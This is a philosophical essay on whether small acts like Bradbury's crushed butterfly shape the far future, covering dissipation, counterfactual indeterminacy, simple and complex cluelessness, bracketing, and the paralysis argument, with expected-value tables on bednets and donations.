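If every event follows necessarily from the one before, only one future can follow an act, so there is no set of futures to sample from. Shiller says that the argument assumes genuine chance and that it is unclear whether any exists.

Something similar may hold even if the weather involves no chance. In *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, Brett Park considers a chaotic atmosphere of this kind. With everything else held fixed, there are many slightly different ways in which one butterfly might flap its wings, and many in which it might not. Over time, each of these two groups of starting states spreads through the possible states of the weather like a drop of ink in a glass of water. Eventually, about the same share of each group leads to a tornado at a given place and time, so the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability, much as Lorenz had proposed.

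If a butterfly flaps its wings and a tornado follows a long time later, the tornado very probably wouldn't have happened without the flap. Any particular tornado is unlikely, and changing almost anything in the distant past amounts to rolling the dice again. Park contrasts the tornado with sunshine over a patch of the Mojave desert, which would probably still occur after such a change because it is likely anyway.

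This removes most of the conflict between Greaves and Shiller. Greaves compares two particular histories, which will differ in who is born and probably in much else, while Shiller compares the chances of broad kinds of history, which may be nearly equal. For example, a person alive today may owe their existence to Richard's mercy even though it did nothing to make the present century peaceful or violent.

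But Park's result holds for systems that mix thoroughly, and human history may not be one of them, since some events, such as the extinction of a species, are permanent. An act that changes the chance of such an event has a lasting effect in one direction, and Shiller exempts acts of that kind. The death of Travis's caveman might be an exception, because it could affect whether there are any humans later, but the butterfly's death is much less likely to be one.

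Shiller thinks ordinary acts rarely have such a direction, partly because we seldom see one in hindsight. That is weak evidence, since we can see only the one history that happened. The better reason is that most ordinary acts have no obvious connection to anything permanent.

Shiller's conclusion would also be little comfort to Eckels, because everyone he knows could be gone even if the general shape of history survives a crushed butterfly.

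### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts an assumption the argument has made so far, that there is such a thing as the future an act would have led to. Suppose you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. Hájek finds it laughable to say that if you had gone to the pub, the next coin somebody tossed would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. It might have landed either way, and the same goes for every later conception of a child that depends on chance.

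Removing chance from the world does little to settle which future a different act would have led to. "If you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and if tiny differences grow, the two arrivals lead to different people being born and different histories. Greaves says that a sufficiently precise description of the act would settle which future follows. Hájek objects that nobody can choose an arrival time to the millisecond, and that even a perfect description of one visit to a pub doesn't specify the state of the rest of the universe.

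Hájek points out that any act disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light. Strictly speaking, nothing the disturbance can reach is independent of what you did. This complicates a natural way to work out what would have happened if you had acted differently, which is to keep the rest of the universe as it actually was. For example, if you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, most people would agree that you would have won by accepting, which assumes that the coin would still have landed heads.

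Lenman had briefly raised the possibility that talk of such alternative histories is nonsense. If it is, nobody can say whether Richard's mercy made the world better or worse, because there is no single history that would have happened instead. Hájek would still compare chances, which vary much less than outcomes. A coin's chance of landing heads, for example, stays at one half however high somebody tosses it. Hájek expects a slightly different arrival at the pub to make almost no difference to the chance of a future Hitler, and refers readers to Shiller on a related point. The objection therefore weakens Lenman's story about Angie more than it weakens dissipation.

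### A safari that crushed nothing

Eckels seems to escape Hájek's problem because he has seen both versions of 2055, but the crushed butterfly may not have caused the differences between them. Suppose, as Bernstein does for the sake of argument, that travelling back makes history run a second time. If some events are genuinely chancy, they could turn out differently the second time, even if the travellers touched nothing. This is an inference from Shiller's assumption, and Shiller doesn't discuss it, but it means that travellers who crushed nothing could also come home to a different president. They would almost certainly come home to different people, since sixty million years of conceptions would have to repeat exactly for the same people to exist.

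Shiller's argument depends on chance events, which the story's world doesn't seem to allow. Lesperance travels back to choose the tyrannosaur and returns in time to join the hunt, apparently finding that his employer still exists. So history in the story must repeat itself unless somebody disturbs it.

Even in that world, Eckels has seen only one version of 2055 in which the butterfly lived and one in which it was crushed. To learn whether its death made a dictator more likely, he would have to compare how often someone like Deutscher won after many safaris that crushed a butterfly and after many that didn't.

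## What does the story imply for people who try to improve the far future?

Ahmed uses his comparison with Eckels to make our neglect of the distant future look selfish. He then defends that neglect with arguments that have little to do with the story's crushed butterfly.

One argument comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Ahmed argues that logic and evidence can't determine how much people should care about anything, and that their moral concern grows out of sympathy, which is strongest for those they see often and those most like them. He compares longtermists to Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who worries about Africa while her own family lives in squalor. This argument would be just as good if everyone could foresee the future perfectly. But if no argument can prove people wrong about what they care about, none can prove Mrs Jellyby wrong either.

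Ahmed's better argument applies even to someone who cares about all generations equally. He borrows a case from the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a police commander has a hundred officers to watch a large crowd. The commander can choose the Scatter plan, in which every officer watches the whole crowd and runs to any trouble, or the Sector plan, in which each officer watches one section and ignores the rest. If the officers are short-sighted and slow, the Sector plan may keep the whole crowd safer. Likewise, each generation may do best to look after itself, its children and its grandchildren. Magna Carta still matters to us, although it came out of the monks' and barons' own quarrels in 1215. They would have done us no good by planning how to control serfs on the Moon.

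This argument assumes that we know little about the future, but it would hold even if the effects of every small act died out within a century. Its weakness is that the Sector plan needs an officer in every section, and later generations can look after themselves only if they exist. A pandemic that killed everyone would harm our own section as well as theirs, so even Ahmed's short-sighted policemen should try to prevent it.

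### The fly and the pandemic

In Ahmed's example, a driver spares a fly and so causes a pandemic. This gives nobody a reason to drive differently, because stopping at the light could just as easily spare a deadly fly. Greaves generalizes this into a reply to worries about the long-run effects of small acts. She accepts that we can't know which of two acts will actually turn out better, but we can still compare their expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

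Suppose that stopping at the light is worth 1 unit because it is safer, and that a pandemic would cost a million units.

| Effect of stopping instead of driving on | Chance | Value | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The road is safer | Certain | +1 | +1 |
| A pandemic happens that driving on would have prevented | 1 in a million | −1,000,000 | −1 |
| A pandemic fails to happen that driving on would have caused | 1 in a million | +1,000,000 | +1 |
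| Total | | | +1 |

The chances of a pandemic are equal either way, so they cancel, and stopping is better by exactly the value of the safer road. That would still be true if a pandemic were a thousand times worse. But if stopping had two chances in a million of leading to a pandemic and driving on had only one, the added risk would exactly offset the value of the safer road.

This is simple cluelessness, in which we have no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable effects to be better than another's. Lenman objected that having no reason to favour either possibility doesn't make them equally likely. If you know only that I am about to take a book from my shelf, you might give it a one-half chance of being red, because it is either red or not, or a one-in-ten chance, because red is one of ten colours you listed.

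Greaves answers that such puzzles refute only a completely general rule that unknown possibilities are equally likely. Everyone still gives an unfamiliar coin an even chance of landing heads. Helping an old lady across the road seems similar, because for every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does.

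The possible unforeseeable effects of two acts are rarely exactly as likely under one act as under the other. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that someone who helps an old lady is more likely than someone who doesn't to be her friend five years later, or to have fallen in love with her son. He therefore requires only that we have no reason to expect one act's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better overall.

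### Bednets and population

Greaves thinks that a harder problem, complex cluelessness, arises when three conditions hold:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another.
2. There are also some reasons to think that they would tend to be substantially worse.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

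Her main example comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they give. Many of them donate to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. In lecture slides, Greaves supposes that $3,000 saves one child under five, who gains about 60 years of healthy life. That is $50 per year of healthy life, which is very cheap.

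But saving children also affects how many people there are. The children may grow up to have children of their own, and parents may have fewer babies once they expect them to survive. A larger population could be good or bad, depending on whether the world has too many people or too few. Greaves also mentions Emily Clough's concern that when foreigners pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may stop demanding more. Greaves thinks that these effects together almost certainly outweigh the 60 years, and that we don't know whether they are good or bad.

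Suppose the side effects are worth 1,000 healthy years, gained or lost. If the chance that they are bad is 30%, the expected value of the donation is 60 + 700 − 300 = 460 years. If the chance is 60%, it is 60 + 400 − 600 = −140 years. The expected value is positive only if the chance is below 53%, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it is. Matching stories don't help here, because the arguments that the world is overpopulated aren't mirror images of the arguments that it is underpopulated.

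A sceptic would say that each donor should pick a probability and act on it. Greaves accepts that this may be correct, but explores using a range of probabilities instead when the evidence doesn't favour one. The donor in the example could then say only that the expected value is between −140 and 460.

Greaves also raises a doubt about her own diagnosis in her slides. Choosing a career or a diet meets the same three conditions, so if people aren't deeply troubled by those choices, something else may explain why they are troubled by donating.

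### Which side effects count?

Friederich tries to separate the side effects that should worry a donor from those that shouldn't. He uses the idea of sensitive causation, where a causal link would break if the surrounding circumstances were slightly different. A light switch works whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so its link to the lamp is fairly insensitive. If helping the old lady leads two strangers to meet and have a son, Max, the link between the help and his birth is sensitive because it depends on countless other details of the day's traffic.

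Friederich argues that it would be arbitrary to single out the help as "the" cause of Max, since many other people's actions that day were just as necessary. This doesn't quite answer a consequentialist, who compares whole outcomes and doesn't need to pick out one cause. Sensitivity matters to a consequentialist instead because, when a link depends on so many unknown details, nobody has grounds for thinking it will run one way rather than the other, so the cluelessness is usually simple.

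Travis mixes the two kinds of link in his speech. His claim that fewer mice mean hungry foxes describes a regular link. The link between a particular dead mouse and a particular caveman is about as sensitive as a link can be.

Friederich reads the worry about bednets in three ways. The first is that saving lives in poor countries leads to overpopulation and ecological collapse, as some writers predicted in the 1940s and 1960s. Since then, life expectancy has risen, child mortality has fallen, and no collapse on that scale has happened. The second is that free nets have harmful side effects where the charity works. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked into whether they make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, hurt local net sellers, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. The third is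 that one of the rescued children will become a brutal military leader. Friederich sets this aside as simple cluelessness because it depends on a long series of coincidences.

He makes a good case for bednets based on their effects over the next few decades. But Greaves was worried about effects over all later time, and no study can show how bednets will affect the population of the year 2500.

### Futures that would last

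In a 2020 talk that Friederich discusses, Greaves suggested dealing with complex cluelessness by choosing acts for their long-term effects from the start. She recommended reducing the risk of human extinction and of terrible states of the world that could become permanent.

This is also the longtermist reply to the claim that the effects of our acts fade. Shiller, who argues that effects dissipate, allows that extinction is permanent. A government or set of values that nobody could replace would be permanent too. Friederich can't think of anything a medieval peasant could have done to improve the prospects of people a thousand years later, but he grants that our time may be unusual. The danger of extinction may be higher than ever, or a technology such as artificial intelligence may soon lock in humanity's values for millions of years.

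*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss, by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. The same calculation applies to mistakes. An effort with a 49% chance of lowering the risk by that much and a 51% chance of raising it by as much would lose at least two million lives in expectation.

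Friederich argues that it is very hard to tell whether an effort to improve the far future will help. His example is research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles that reflect sunlight into the stratosphere. The research could show that the method works, governments could then plan for it and use it, and temperatures would fall. But once governments see it as an option, they may do less to cut emissions, and the planet could end up warmer. The particles would also change rainfall.

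These links are fairly insensitive, so they can't be set aside as butterfly effects. No one can study them the way GiveWell studied bednets either, because there is no record to examine and even a small trial might weaken the resolve to cut emissions. Friederich gives other examples. Reducing nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting, and research on dangerous pathogens could cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. Warning people about a neglected danger could give someone the idea of using it.

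This shows that efforts to protect the far future can backfire, but it doesn't show that we can't tell whether they will. Friederich says that safe exceptions are surprisingly hard to find, but he doesn't rule them out. He also accepts that some of these efforts may be excellent if our time is unusual. But he rejects the idea that a donor who feels clueless about bednets will feel less clueless after switching to the far future.

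### Leaving out what we can't judge

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) go further in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, using Friederich's examples to argue that we should usually leave the far future out of the decision. They call this bracketing, and illustrate it with a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. In their example, future generations lose 100 units if the world's resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% after a donation to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after one to the malaria charity.

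| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future generations (expected) | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 0 | −70 to 5 | −60 to 15 |
| Make-A-Wish Foundation | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The total for the malaria charity may be higher or lower than 6, so we can't rank the two donations by the usual comparison. If we set future generations aside, the malaria charity comes out ahead by 10 to 1. In practice this is close to Ahmed's Sector plan, but Kollin and colleagues don't claim that future people matter less. They leave them out because nobody can tell which donation would be better for them.

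The simplest version of the rule, "bottom-up" bracketing, can go badly wrong. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 to either Ben or Carl, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. The other option gives Ann nothing, but gives 20 to whichever man would have missed out under the first. The second option is certain to produce more in total, 20 units rather than 11. But we can't say which option is better for Ben, or which is better for Carl, so the rule leaves both men out of the comparison and picks the first option because Ann gets 1 unit. If we counted Ben and Carl as one household, the same rule would pick the second.

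Kollin and colleagues prefer a "top-down" version, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom we can make a comparison. Here that is all three, so it picks the second option. But both versions can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time could give something up and get nothing in return. Kollin and colleagues prevent this by adding a rule for sequences of choices, but they admit that the rule may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information.

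Longtermists have also replied to the underlying claim that we are clueless. In a passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range of estimates would include one as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on reducing AI risk. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified. They add that many possible futures haven't occurred to us, and that there is no principled way to decide how likely these are.

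In August 2026, the EA Forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* on that last point. It invited replies to a series of essays by Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of the bracketing paper, on how unawareness affects people who try to do good impartially. The event drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). Elliott Thornley won first prize for directly challenging DiGiovanni's argument. Magnus Vinding, who proposed "degrees of justification" as an answer to cluelessness, shared second prize with a pseudonymous writer who defended bottom-up bracketing, the version that Kollin and colleagues reject.

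The organisers had also offered up to $50,000 for what PhilEvents' *CFP* describes as a decisive critique or a genuinely original solution. The judges did not award it, and Aldred and Tremlett report that their minds had "not been significantly changed". This is only weak evidence that the critics were wrong, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had co-written the bracketing paper.

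A judge quoted in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* argued that it isn't enough to stop judging acts by their consequences. On any plausible moral view, we should save two drowning children instead of one, other things being equal. Anyone who holds such a view then has to explain why the children's unknown effects on the future don't matter.

### Travis's rule as an ethic

Travis tells his clients to touch nothing rather than trying to calculate the consequences of their actions. This rule is easier to defend if causing harm is worse than failing to do good. Many people who reject consequentialism believe something like this, and think it is wrong to kill one person to save another, even though the number of deaths is the same.

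MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who gives more weight to causing harm than to doing an equal amount of good ought to do almost nothing. They describe a pair of enchanted dice that earn whoever rolls them a dollar, but also save a life if the roll is below average and kill someone if it isn't. If killing is twice as bad as saving is good, and each is equally likely, the expected value of rolling is ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½, so the dollar doesn't justify it.

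Driving to the supermarket is similar, because it can change which people are born. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Of every hundred motorists who exist only because of the drive, about one will be in a fatal crash. The drive also prevents the births of others who would have caused such crashes. For a consequentialist, the deaths caused and prevented cancel in expectation, like the pandemics at the traffic light, but someone who gives extra weight to harm would find that together they give a reason to stay at home.

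One objection is that the drive is no more likely to harm any given person than to help them, so nobody has grounds for complaint. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian whenever stopping would cause more deaths on board. It might improve everyone's chances of survival, but they think most people would still find it wrong to buy one. The comparison is imperfect because the ambulance's makers know exactly how it will kill people.

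MacAskill and Mogensen reject paralysis as absurd. They think the best way for non-consequentialists to avoid this conclusion is to devote their lives to improving the long-term future, since the expected benefits could then outweigh the unforeseen harms. This works only if we can tell that such efforts do more good than harm. If Friederich is right that they often backfire, people who give extra weight to harm have even more reason than consequentialists to worry about them. Friederich suggests a simpler answer, that people aren't responsible for harms that depend on so many coincidences.

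Doing nothing may also cause harm. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case in which an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. Lying still seems to be a way of killing that person. They still think that inactivity normally counts as letting things happen, but say they are "not totally confident" that their argument supports keeping still. The closest thing to Travis's Path in their paper is a sealed bomb shelter in Utah. Nothing you did inside would disturb the outside world, but buying it, stocking it and travelling there would.

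Travis's rule makes sense for a time traveller because 2055 has already happened. If the hunters could touch nothing, they would return to the president they left, whereas any disturbance would bring them back to a present they know nothing about. Anyone who is glad that Keith won therefore has a reason to stay on the Path. Nobody alive today has a known future to protect. Someone who stays in bed still changes the traffic, and so who is born, and the year 2500 is just as unknown to them as if they had gone out. But if they stay in bed instead of giving $3,000 for bednets, they can foresee one effect, which by Greaves's figures is the death of a young child.
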